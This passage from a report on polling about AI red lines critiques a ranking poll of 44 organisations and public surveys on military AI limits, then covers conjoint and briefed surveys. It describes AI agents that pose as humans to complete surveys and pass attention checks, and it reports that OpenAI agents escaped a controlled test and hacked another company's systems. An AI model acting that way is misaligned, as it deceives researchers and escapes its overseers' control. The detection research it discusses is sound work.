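Pairwise majority voting fails to produce an order when the majorities form a cycle. The Borda count always produces one, but it violates the fifth condition. In the original example, weapons advice beats self-copying by 125 points to 95. Now suppose the 35 people who ranked self-copying first, weapons advice second and surveillance third swap their last two choices. Nobody has changed their mind about weapons advice versus self-copying, yet weapons advice falls to 90 points, below self-copying on 95, and surveillance goes from last to first with 115.

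The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Arrow's fifth condition compares two sets of preferences over the same options. This differs from the common description of the condition as a guarantee that adding or removing an option won't affect the others. Splitting a ban changes the options, so it is a closely related problem rather than a direct case of the theorem.

Rankings are still useful despite Arrow's theorem. If nearly everyone ranks the same ban first, any sensible rule will put it first. When opinion is divided, different rules can produce different winners, and organisers can check for this by applying several rules to the same answers. The case for setting a ban first is much stronger if it comes first under all of them than if it wins only when first choices alone are counted.

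Ratings partly avoid the problem Arrow identified, because he considered only rankings. If respondents grade each ban as "unacceptable to cross", "serious" or "minor", the grades contain information that a ranking leaves out. But they help only if people mean roughly the same thing by the labels, and organisers still have to choose how to summarise the grades. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, five voters grade three candidates from 0 to 4. One candidate has the highest average, another has the highest median (the middle grade), and the third beats both others in pairwise votes.

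Averages also reward exaggeration. An organisation that wants its own ban to win can give it the top grade and its closest rival the bottom one, even if it considers both important. The median is harder to shift this way, because raising a grade that is already above the median changes nothing. Its defenders value it for this reason, although critics have found cases where voters can still manipulate it. The risk of exaggeration is probably greater in a survey of campaign organisations than in a poll of the public, since organisations know what they want from the result.

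### The poll of 44 organisations

One poll put binding red lines at the top of a list of ten AI governance priorities. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025) describes the poll, which The Future Society and the French think tank Renaissance Numérique ran after a public consultation for the Paris AI summit. At an event during the summit, 61 participants proposed ways to fill gaps in AI governance. The organisers condensed the proposals into 15 priorities, then cut them to ten "for easier voting". From 15 to 25 February 2025, 44 organisations that described themselves as civil society groups, think tanks or academic institutions ranked the ten anonymously online. A first place earned ten points and a tenth place earned one.

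| Priority | Average score |
|---|---|
| Legally binding red lines | 7.25 |
| Independent audits, with penalties for noncompliance | 6.52 |
| Crisis management and rapid response | 5.98 |
| Whistleblower protection | 5.27 |
| A strong role for civil society | 4.73 |
| Support for AI safety institutes | 4.36 |
| Independent scientific reports | 4.21 |
| "AI for Good" projects | 3.77 |
| Sustainability, equity and labour protections | 3.57 |
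| Regular AI summits | 3.16 |

If every organisation had ranked all ten priorities, each would have given 55 points (10 + 9 + … + 1), and the averages would sum to 55. They sum to 48.82, so some lists were incomplete. About 272 points are missing across the 44 lists. A list that ranks only one priority is missing 45 points, the most possible, so at least seven organisations left something out, and possibly all 44 did. These calculations, and those below, are this report's own.

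The missing points result from how Slido, the polling tool, scores incomplete rankings. According to Slido's *Create and run a ranking poll* (2021), an option that a participant does not rank gets zero, and the total is still divided by everyone who took part. Slido staff later confirmed to a user that people could rank only some of the options. An organisation that ranked three priorities therefore gave the other seven no points, although they would have received an average of four points each if it had ranked all ten.

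A blank does not mean the organisation considered those seven equally bad. *Exponential-Family Random Graph Models for Rank-Order Relational Data* (2012) makes this point about surveys that record only a person's top three, where the rest rank lower but in an unknown order. Giving each blank the average of the unused points would keep the total at 55 without assuming that the organisation rated the seven very low.

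Scoring blanks as zero also gives short lists extra weight. An organisation that ranks only red lines puts them ten points ahead of audits, while one that also ranks audits second puts red lines one point ahead. Correcting for this could narrow or widen the published gap between the two, depending on which priority organisations left out more often.

Even without this problem, 44 lists are too few to separate first place from second. Jeanmaire and colleagues give no margin of error, but we can estimate how large a gap chance could produce. If people rank n options at random, the difference between two options' points has a variance of n(n + 1)/6, or 18.3 for ten options. With 44 respondents, the standard error of the average difference is the square root of 18.3/44, or about 0.65 points. Chance alone would therefore keep the gap between two given options below about 1.3 points 95% of the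 time.

Red lines lead audits by 0.73 points, well within that range. They lead crisis management by 1.27, which is borderline, and the role for civil society by 2.52. The threshold also applies to a single comparison chosen in advance, and ten options allow 45 comparisons. A cautious correction for this raises the threshold to roughly 2.1 points, and red lines still lead every option from fifth place down by more than that. So the poll supports the claim that these organisations consider binding red lines one of the most urgent priorities, but not that they want red lines more than audits.

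This is only a rough check, since organisations don't rank at random and some of these lists were incomplete. A better check would use the individual lists to count how many organisations placed red lines above audits and how many did the reverse. We can't generalise from any such calculation to civil society as a whole, because the organisers circulated the poll through their networks and took whoever answered. Jeanmaire and colleagues describe the sample as modest and the result as a starting point rather than a definitive ranking.

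They also describe higher averages as "stronger consensus", but an average is weak evidence of agreement. Red lines would score 7.25 if 22 organisations ranked them first, 11 ranked them sixth and 11 ranked them seventh, which would be a deep split. They would score the same if 11 organisations ranked them third and 33 ranked them fourth. Everyone would then roughly agree, but nobody would consider red lines the top priority. To show consensus, the organisers would have to publish how many organisations put each item in each place.

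The poll's biggest limitation for anyone choosing red lines is that it treated them as a single item. Organisations had to weigh binding red lines against audits, summits and whistleblower protection, and the item described the red lines only as banning some "high-risk or uncontrollable AI systems" that conflict with human rights obligations. One respondent may have been thinking of facial recognition in public places and another of AI systems that copy themselves. Jeanmaire and colleagues suggest that the examples in the IDAIS statement "likely contributed" to the result, but the poll had no questions about which prohibitions respondents had in mind or why they ranked red lines first.

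The item also combines a limit with a means of enforcing it, even though an organisation might want red lines but prefer voluntary ones. In a follow-up, researchers could replace it with eight or ten specific bans, ask whether each should be law, and use best-worst scaling to rank them. They would then ask separately about audits and penalties as ways to enforce each ban.

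## Polling the population

The Paris poll showed only the views of the 44 organisations that took part. To estimate the views of a whole country, pollsters question one or two thousand people meant to resemble its population. In polls on AI limits so far, the wording of questions has affected results more than random sampling error has. The same public can appear to support a limit strongly or only weakly, depending on the alternatives the question offers.

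### Sampling, weighting and the margin of error

In a random sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, so the sample differs from the population only by luck. The margin of error measures how far luck is likely to push a result. If a share p of n respondents gives some answer, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true share. About 95% of random samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of that share.

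*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), reports a survey of 1,976 American adults. The polling company Morning Consult interviewed them online on 25 February 2026. The margin of error, at 95% confidence, is largest when half the sample gives a particular answer. It is then 1.96 × √(0.25/1,976) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points, which ITIF rounds to 2. If 53% of the sample gave an answer, the true share is probably between 51% and 55%. Halving the margin would take four times as many respondents.

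That margin applies to one percentage in the full sample. For the lead of one answer over another, the formula is 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n), so a result of 53% to 29% in this survey is a lead of 24 points, give or take 3.9. The margin is also larger for subgroups. If a third of respondents are Republicans, a percentage for Republicans alone has a margin of almost 4 points.

Real samples rarely match the population, so pollsters weight the answers. Suppose people without a degree make up 60% of adults but only 40% of a sample. Each of them then counts one and a half times, and each graduate counts two-thirds. This corrects the balance but makes the result less precise, because it depends more on fewer people. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, surveyed 51,993 Americans. The formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of error of 0.43 points, but Anthropic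 states 0.6, probably because of the weighting. A simple random sample of about 27,000 people would have the same margin.

The formula also assumes random selection, but many online polls draw on opt-in panels. Weighting can balance such a sample only on the traits the pollster weights by, which for Morning Consult's ITIF survey were gender, age, race, education and region. If panel members are more at ease with technology than other people of the same age and education, those weights will not correct for the difference. People who are never online cannot take part. Anthropic describes the population it surveyed as internet users aged 16 and over, but weights the results to match all residents of that age. A larger sample doesn't reduce this kind of error. If a panel leans four points too far towards one answer, a sample of 50,000 of its members will too, despite the small margin of error.

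### The Pentagon and Anthropic as a test of wording

In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to grant the military broader access to Claude or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic continued to refuse to let Claude be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. By early March, the Pentagon had formally designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued. Both restrictions are use red lines that the company set itself and no law required.

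Three polls asked about the dispute within about two weeks of one another: ITIF's survey, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), and the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult ran for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards.

| Poll | Question in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 February, 1,976 adults | Do technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products can be used, even if the government wants to use them differently? | Yes 67% |
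| ITIF, same survey | Should AI companies be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or have to give the military full access for national security? | Allowed to restrict 53%; full access 29% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, 6–8 March, 2,200 adults | If a company refuses to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, what should the government do? | Negotiate limits or safeguards 41%; ban the company from doing business in the US 16%; require it to allow those uses 12%; not sure 31% |
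| Change Research, 8–12 March, 1,541 registered voters | What should happen if a company does not want the military to use its AI for certain purposes? | Company decides 42%; compromise 23%; military may use it 17% |
| Change Research, same survey | Do you side with Anthropic, whose rules aim to prevent misuse, or with Hegseth, who says AI companies must support national defence without conditions? | Anthropic 47%; Hegseth 31%; not sure 21% |

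In the ITIF survey, support for the companies fell from 67% to 53% when the question mentioned what the military would lose. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first question was about whether companies have a responsibility to set limits and the second was about whether they should be allowed to. Someone may think a company ought to set limits and still want the military to prevail in a dispute. Even so, a campaigner who quotes only the 67% is citing answers people gave before they heard the other side's case.

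The answers a poll offers also affect its results. When Change Research offered a compromise, 17% sided with the military and 42% with Anthropic. When it asked people to choose between Anthropic and Hegseth, support for the government's side rose to 31%, while support for the company rose only to 47%. Americans for Responsible Innovation did not let respondents say that the government should simply accept the refusal. Anyone who thought so had to pick "negotiate" or "not sure", which may help explain why almost a third chose "not sure".

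Naming a politician probably turned the question into one about party loyalty. On ITIF's question, which named nobody, 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans would let companies restrict military use, a gap of 15 points. On Change Research's question about Anthropic and Hegseth, 78% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans took the company's side, a gap of 64 points. Some of the increase may have other causes, since the second poll covered registered voters and came after the Pentagon had acted against the company. Even so, an organiser who wants to know whether people support a ban on AI mass surveillance should leave cabinet members out of the question.

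Most of these questions measure opinion on who should set the limits, not on whether the limits are right. A respondent might want a strict ban on autonomous weapons but think Congress should write it. Some respondents said much the same in their open-ended answers to Change Research.

### Unformed opinions, agreement and headlines

In the ITIF survey, 56% of respondents had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and only 12% had heard a lot. Yet 82% picked a side on whether companies may restrict military use, so many must have formed an opinion during the interview. Such answers can still reflect settled values, such as a dislike of government surveillance, but they are likely to change with the wording of the question. One remedy is a briefed survey, which gives people background and arguments before they answer.

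Respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, which survey researchers call acquiescence or agreement bias. Two consecutive questions from Americans for Responsible Innovation may show it. 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment", but only 57% disagreed when asked next whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a human life. At least 4% of the sample must have agreed with both.

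There are other possible explanations besides agreement bias. The word "ever" prompts people to think of exceptions, and someone who wants human judgment in general might still allow a ship's missile defences to fire by themselves. The second question also began "Do you believe" but offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", which may have confused people. A pollster can separate these causes by showing a random half of the sample each statement and the other half its exact opposite.

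A poll's sponsor chooses its questions and which results to headline. *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026), written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, announced that three-quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. That figure matches the responses to the question on human judgment over lethal force. For surveillance, however, the announcement's 76% is the share who were *concerned* after reading that "some experts warn" about it. When the poll asked directly about limits on the government's use of AI surveillance tools, 57% were in favour and 26% against.

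Change Research's summary states that support for Anthropic's position "holds across party lines", although 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth. ITIF's memo gives two different splits on whether penalising Anthropic was government overreach. One is 50% to 35%, among people aware of the dispute. The other, in the list of key statistics, is 47% to 29%, with no indication of whom it covers. Readers can find these discrepancies only because the pollsters published detailed results.

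### How a rival changes the answer

Autonomous weapons appear on several lists of proposed red lines, but public support for restricting them depends on what exactly would be forbidden. In the ITIF survey, 79% said that a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force. A smaller majority, 62%, did not want to deploy AI-controlled weapons, including 49% who would still research them and 13% who opposed even research. Another 21% wanted to develop and deploy them.

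Opinion also depends on what other countries do. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report a 2025 Gallup poll in which 39% supported American development of autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53% supported it and 32% opposed it.

Some respondents who reject a weapons ban that binds only their own country may accept one that also binds its rivals, if they believe inspectors could catch violations. Others may reject the weapons under any conditions. A question that leaves out what rivals would do mixes these groups together, which matters to anyone who wants to base a treaty on the poll.

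### When "regulate" competes with "ban"

The largest test of public support for legal red lines used the AI Act. Lima, Gasiola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, analysed answers from 1,413 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States, recruited through the survey company Qualtrics. The researchers described 48 AI systems without giving their categories under the Act. Of these systems, 12 pose minimal risk, 26 pose high risk and must meet mandatory requirements, and 10 are prohibited.

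Each participant first read the Act's definitions of "AI system" and "risk" and had to pass a comprehension test. They then saw four of the systems, chosen at random. For each system, they rated the danger to 13 rights and values, such as health, equality and democracy, from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme), then chose whether it should be banned, "regulated in some way" or left unregulated. The shares below follow from the study's regression estimates.

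| Category in the AI Act | Ban | Regulate in some way | Do not regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 8.5% | 80.9% | 10.6% |
| High risk | 13.6% | 80.2% | 6.2% |
| Prohibited | 17.6% | 77.0% | 5.4% |

Participants were about twice as likely to want a ban on the prohibited systems as on the minimal-risk ones, but more than three-quarters would allow even prohibited systems under some kind of rule. Their risk ratings also differed little between the categories, with prohibited systems averaging less than one point above minimal-risk ones on every right and value. Support for a ban was highest, at about one person in four, for two systems related to elections. One would alter a person's face in a political advertisement to influence voters, and the other would guess people's politics from their appearance and behaviour to target them with advertisements.

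Answers of "regulated in some way" do not show that Europeans reject the Act's red lines, because the option is easy to choose and covers everything from a warning label to rules so strict that nobody could comply. Lima and colleagues note that people who prefer regulation may still want to forbid every system that fails to meet minimum standards.

The descriptions were also milder than the law's wording. The Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, but the researchers left out the harm because mentioning it might have pushed people towards a ban. Participants instead read about a system that infers a person's income to show them targeted political advertisements. Another item included a benefit, describing a system that tracks pedestrians in a public park "to prevent pickpocketing". By contrast, the 54% in the ITIF survey who rejected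 AI-powered mass surveillance did so by choosing a statement that it was too dangerous and violated civil liberties. Neither poll shows how many people would forbid surveillance after hearing both its dangers and its uses.

A fairer question would define the middle option, for example by asking whether a city's police may use live facial recognition whenever they see fit, only with a judge's warrant, or never. Only respondents who choose "never" want a red line. In the ITIF survey, 46% said the government should use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a warrant, which would limit the technology but not ban it.

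Differences between the four countries were small. Americans and Germans were slightly more inclined to ban the prohibited systems than the French and Spanish. This is weak but useful evidence that a common minimum standard would not offend the public in any of the four, but it does not extend to countries such as China or India.

### What 51,993 answers can and cannot show

Anthropic ran its survey through the polling company YouGov in November and December 2025, before the dispute with the Pentagon. Seventy-one percent of respondents said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI. A majority wanted more than a minimal government role in only two of the eight areas covered, privacy (56%) and child safety (52%).

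The survey is large enough to compare groups well. For example, 74% of the 2,717 respondents who used AI every day both at work and at home wanted government involvement, so heavy users do not seem to oppose regulation as a group. Comparisons between small states are less reliable, because the margin of error in Wyoming is 9.1 points. Anthropic plans to repeat the survey, so these results also provide a baseline.

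But Anthropic does not report asking whether any specific use or behaviour should be banned. The closest thing to a ranking is a list of 20 possible harms. Job loss worried the most respondents (64%), ahead of people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). Respondents were more concerned about criminals, surveillance and terrorists than about AI "going rogue".

These fears don't directly show which red lines people want. Someone who worries about losing their job may want retraining or higher unemployment benefits rather than a ban on software that can do it. Someone who thinks rogue AI is unlikely might not worry about it, but still want to forbid AI systems that copy themselves because the damage would be permanent. The threshold for "worried" was also low, as it included people who were only "somewhat worried". Anthropic would have to ask people directly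 which prohibitions they would put first.

The survey includes a little evidence on enforcement. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% of respondents put legal liability for AI companies among their top three answers, 29% included independent watchdogs with real power, and 27% included slowing development. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. These results count against relying on voluntary promises to uphold red lines, but they don't show which red lines companies should be liable for crossing.

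### Answers written by language models

All of this assumes that a person answered the questions. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completed surveys while posing as a human. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions that pollsters use to catch careless respondents and simple bots. Westwood also found that 10 to 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign, each with about 1,600 respondents.

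Those races were very close. By contrast, reversing ITIF's result of 53% to 29% would take about 475 extra fake answers, all on the same side, or almost a fifth of the enlarged sample. A small number of fakes is therefore unlikely to overturn broad support for a limit. It could more easily change the outcome of a narrow contest over which red line comes first, and companies, campaigners and governments could all have reasons to influence the result.

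The experiment showed what is possible but not how often it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that finishing one survey is much easier than surviving in a well-run panel, where an agent would need a credible account history and have to get past checks for coordinated activity. They also complain that nobody can reproduce the result because Westwood withheld the code. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the matter, but their distinction between finishing one survey and surviving in a panel is sensible.

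In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tests for detecting AI agents to 211 people whom they watched in person and to several AI agents. They kept the five tests that humans rarely failed and agents often did, then ran them on seven online platforms. Only 2.4% of the verified humans failed any of the five. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, 19.6% on Qualtrics and 41% on a service that draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The Prolific rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of the verified humans. Concern about AI agents answering surveys therefore seems justified for some sources of respondents and exaggerated for others.

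These rates only approximate the share of machines. Each platform supplied between 76 and 205 responses, so the Qualtrics figure has a margin of error of nearly 8 points. Some respondents who failed may have been people pasting in text. The tests never caught an agent whose designer knew all of them, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, and each survey paid $1. That loss should deter anyone trying to make money, but someone trying to sway a poll on AI rules might accept it.

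Responses that failed the tests changed the results. When asked how ethical it is to use AI to fill in surveys, respondents who failed rated it 2.47 on average, while those who passed rated it 1.04. A poll about AI may be especially vulnerable to this distortion if AI agents answer questions about AI differently from people.

Zhang and colleagues did not test Morning Consult, Change Research, Gallup or YouGov. Lima and colleagues did recruit through Qualtrics, and they screened participants with attention and comprehension checks that Westwood's agent would probably have passed. We can't infer that a fifth of their participants were machines, because the two samples were separate and humans may have produced many of the failures. But it would be worth repeating the study on a platform with a lower failure rate.

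Humans also make polls less reliable. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a worldwide trade in survey accounts, run by people who give false answers for money. Real participants may also get help from a chatbot. In a pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Chatbot use is a bigger problem when people are asked to explain their choices than when they only tick a box.

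### Polls after the break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. An event like this could make people care more about behaviour red lines, such as a ban on autonomous cyberattacks. Several polls followed, but none asked people to rank prohibitions.

The best evidence that public opinion has changed is a small shift between two polls. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, in which 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. If the August sample was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of almost 4 points. The August poll also came after the attack, so it doesn't measure opinion before it.

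Other polls found widespread concern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. These importance ratings don't show which goal people would choose if they had to.

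Earlier polling also produced high figures. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes a July survey in which 72% preferred slowing AI down and 8% speeding it up, though the survey's sponsor favoured caution. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll after the break-ins, 55% said a slowdown would be good and 13% said it would be bad. The two polls used different questions, samples and answer options, so the lower figure does not show that support has fallen. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from mid-September, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

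The public seems to have worried more about people misusing AI than about AI going rogue both before and after the summer of 2026. Anthropic's respondents ranked the two concerns this way in late 2025, and Brian O'Neill, an associate dean of computing and engineering at Quinnipiac, described the same pattern in September 2026. If this order also holds for prohibitions, the public would probably put red lines on AI use ahead of most red lines on AI behaviour. To find out, a pollster would have to ask similar samples the same ranking question before and after an incident.

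### A checklist for polls on red lines

- **Sample.** Did the pollster select people at random or draw on an opt-in panel? Who had no chance of taking part?
- **Margin.** Is a lead larger than about twice the printed margin? Is a subgroup large enough to support the claim about it?
- **The limit.** Does the question name one act and say who would have to obey? Does it concern the ban itself, or only how worried people are?
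- **Alternatives.** Could respondents choose strict regulation as well as a ban, and did the question say what "regulation" meant?
- **Conditions.** Did respondents know what the ban would cost and whether it would bind other countries?
- **Knowledge.** How many had heard of the issue, and could they answer "not sure"?
- **Balance.** Did some respondents see the opposite statement? Does the wording name a politician or cite unnamed experts?
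- **Sponsor.** Who paid, and did they publish every question with its full results? Does the headline match the question that was actually asked?
- **Real people.** How did the pollster screen out AI agents and paid fraud, and did anyone try the screening on verified humans?
- **Change over time.** If the poll claims that opinion moved, did the same question go to a comparable sample before the event?

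## Asking about enforcement when choices have costs

A poll can pass every check on that list and still reveal little about enforcement, because most people approve of almost any rule when they give up nothing for it. In a 2024 survey described in Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, 72% of respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development and 64% wanted an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. At least 37% must have backed both positions. These figures don't help an organiser choose between audits, licences and fines, since all three would probably win a majority.

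Support for AI guardrails can fall when people consider the trade-offs. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) covers a survey for the AI policy group Fathom. In it, 2,036 people rated 20 principles, then considered them again with trade-offs such as higher costs for taxpayers. Support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to cede control.

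Forcing people to choose between policies also helps. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, did this with 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative offered. But a government could enforce such standards through audits, licences or fines, so the result does not show which of these methods voters want.

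Researchers can go further by having respondents choose between whole packages of rules, as in a conjoint experiment, or read the case against a proposal before judging it, as in a briefed survey.

### How a conjoint experiment works

Each respondent sees two proposals side by side and picks one, then does the same with new pairs for perhaps ten rounds. Each proposal has several features, such as who checks compliance and what the penalty is, and a computer sets each feature at random.

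Suppose respondents judge 1,000 pairs of packages for enforcing a ban on self-copying AI. They see 2,000 packages and choose half of them.

| Feature | Level | Times shown | Times chosen | Marginal mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Independent inspectors | 1,000 | 580 | 58% |
| Who checks | The company itself | 1,000 | 420 | 42% |
| Penalty | Shutting the system down | 1,000 | 510 | 51% |
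| Penalty | A fine | 1,000 | 490 | 49% |

The marginal mean of a level is the share of packages containing it that respondents chose. In a choice between two packages, the overall average is always 50%, so a level at 50% neither helps nor hurts a package. Here the marginal mean varies by 16 points with the choice of inspector but by only two with the penalty. The penalty can't explain the 16-point gap, because packages with inspectors carried fines about as often as the others did.

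A marginal mean reflects how much people care about a feature as well as which option they prefer, so a marginal mean of 58% for inspectors does not show that 58% of people want them. Suppose 60 people out of 100 would slightly prefer companies to check themselves, but choose by the penalty and consider the checker only when the penalties are the same. The other 40 always choose inspectors. When two packages differ only in who checks, inspectors lose by 60 to 40. When the packages also differ in penalty, the 60 choose the package with inspectors half the time, so inspectors win by 70 to 30 on average. The two kinds of pair are equally common, so inspectors win 55% of the time overall, even though most people would rather companies checked themselves.

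### What people in seven countries chose

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment on AI regulation in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their packages had three features with two levels each:

- **Purpose:** to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or technological innovation in AI.
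- **Who develops the rules:** government authorities or technology firms.
- **Level:** national or international.

Each person judged nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

Packages aimed at safety had a marginal mean of about 56%, against 44% for those aimed at innovation. This 12-point gap was about four times as large as each of the gaps favouring government over firms and international over national rules. The software never paired two identical packages, but the two still shared any given feature about 43% of the time. In those pairs the feature couldn't affect the choice, which pulls its marginal means towards 50%. When the two packages differed in aim, respondents must therefore have picked safety about 61% of the time.

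The table shows the gaps in percentage points. A minus sign means respondents preferred the other option, and an asterisk marks gaps that chance could plausibly explain.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
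| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Lundgren and Tallberg write that the preference for safety holds across countries, but the evidence for India and China is weak. They also found that the preference was 8.5 points smaller among well-paid, highly educated professionals than among people with none of those advantages. A consultation that mostly reaches professionals would therefore probably understate how much the public prefers safety.

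Respondents also rated every package from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). In the published estimates, average ratings ranged from about 4.5 for the least popular package to about 4.8 for the most popular, all above the midpoint of 4. The choices separated the eight packages more clearly than the ratings, which alone would make support look about equal. Respondents chose the least popular package about 41% of the time and the most popular about 59% of the time.

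The finding on safety is fairly robust. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them hardly changed the results. People chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen mattered almost as much as whether it aimed at safety or innovation. This order effect did not distort the marginal means, because each level appeared equally often in both positions.

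The preference for government over firms is less secure, because it depended on how many choices people had already made. The published figures imply a gap of about half a point in the first set of three pairs and about four points in the later sets. People may have worked out their views as they went along or just got tired. Either way, the first answers are probably closer to what an ordinary poll would find.

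### What the results mean for an international agreement

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments for an international agreement. The United States and China matter most to such an agreement because they lead in AI, but they are also the two countries where respondents did not prefer international rules. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. This was true even for warfare, where international rules were most popular overall but Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules.

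Campaigners therefore can't claim that the publics of both leading powers are demanding international rules, but the results don't show that either public would reject them. When the two packages differed in level, Chinese respondents still chose the international one about 46% of the time. American respondents seem to care much more about what AI rules are for than about which level of government makes them. A red lines campaign in the United States would probably do better to stress the harm a limit prevents than the fact that it is international.

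We can learn less about enforcement from the study, because Lundgren and Tallberg varied three broad features and did not test audits, licences or fines. An "international" package meant rules agreed by many countries, with no mention of foreign inspectors or of what happens to a country that cheats. Respondents also did not learn how much innovation they would lose by choosing safety. Lundgren and Tallberg reasonably kept the packages simple so that people could compare them, but this left "safety" as vague as "regulated in some way" was in the study of the AI Act.

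### Briefing people before they answer

A survey that briefs respondents first can describe enforcement in more detail. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 American adults in July and August 2025, and *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the full questionnaire. Respondents first read about the benefits and dangers of AI. For most of the proposals, they then rated how convincing they found the arguments for and against. Finally, they scored the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", and said whether they favoured or opposed it.

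Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report on an earlier round with many of the same proposals.

| Proposal | Favour, 2024 | Favour, 2025 | Scored 6 or more, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-required tests before use, for AI that makes major decisions about people | 81% | 79% | 70% |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | 77% | 78% | 70% |
| Disclosure of how companies trained their AI | 72% | 74% | 65% |
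| Labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) | 83% | 80% | 74% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| Treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with UN inspections | 81% | 74% | 66% |

These majorities are more informative than those in an ordinary poll because respondents had seen objections to testing. Between 59% and 69% found each of the five arguments against it convincing, including that it would slow innovation and raise prices, while 77% to 84% found each of the five arguments in favour convincing. Some respondents may call any argument convincing, but most still seem to support testing after being reminded of its drawbacks.

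The survey was much worse at showing which proposal people wanted most, because all six won between 74% and 80% support in 2025. Some of that support was also lukewarm. In 2025, 74% favoured the weapons treaty, but only 66% scored it above "just tolerable". The result for audits is closer to an ordinary poll result than it appears, because respondents had just read ten arguments about testing but saw no separate arguments about audits.

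The treaty in the Maryland question would require member countries to disclose how their weapons use AI and let a UN agency inspect them, and 74% of Americans favoured it. In the Fathom survey, only 34% supported international cooperation if the United States had to cede control. The two results don't conflict, because the Maryland question concerned one specific weapon, came after arguments about civilian deaths, and combined the ban and its enforcement. The Maryland result is also consistent with Lundgren and Tallberg's finding, since people can favour a treaty and be just as happy with a national law.

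In *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the programme says that support for the treaty "declined a little" from 81%. The drop is larger than sampling error would normally produce, but some of it may be due to who was asked. The 2024 round sampled 3,610 registered voters from one supplier's panels, while the 2025 round sampled adults whether or not they were registered, and used other panels.

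The 2024 survey also included a question closer to a behaviour red line. In response, 77% supported a treaty under which people could always shut down large-scale AI systems that got out of control and an international agency would inspect those systems. The programme did not repeat the question in 2025, so there is no data on whether support has changed for the proposal that matters most to campaigners worried about loss of control.

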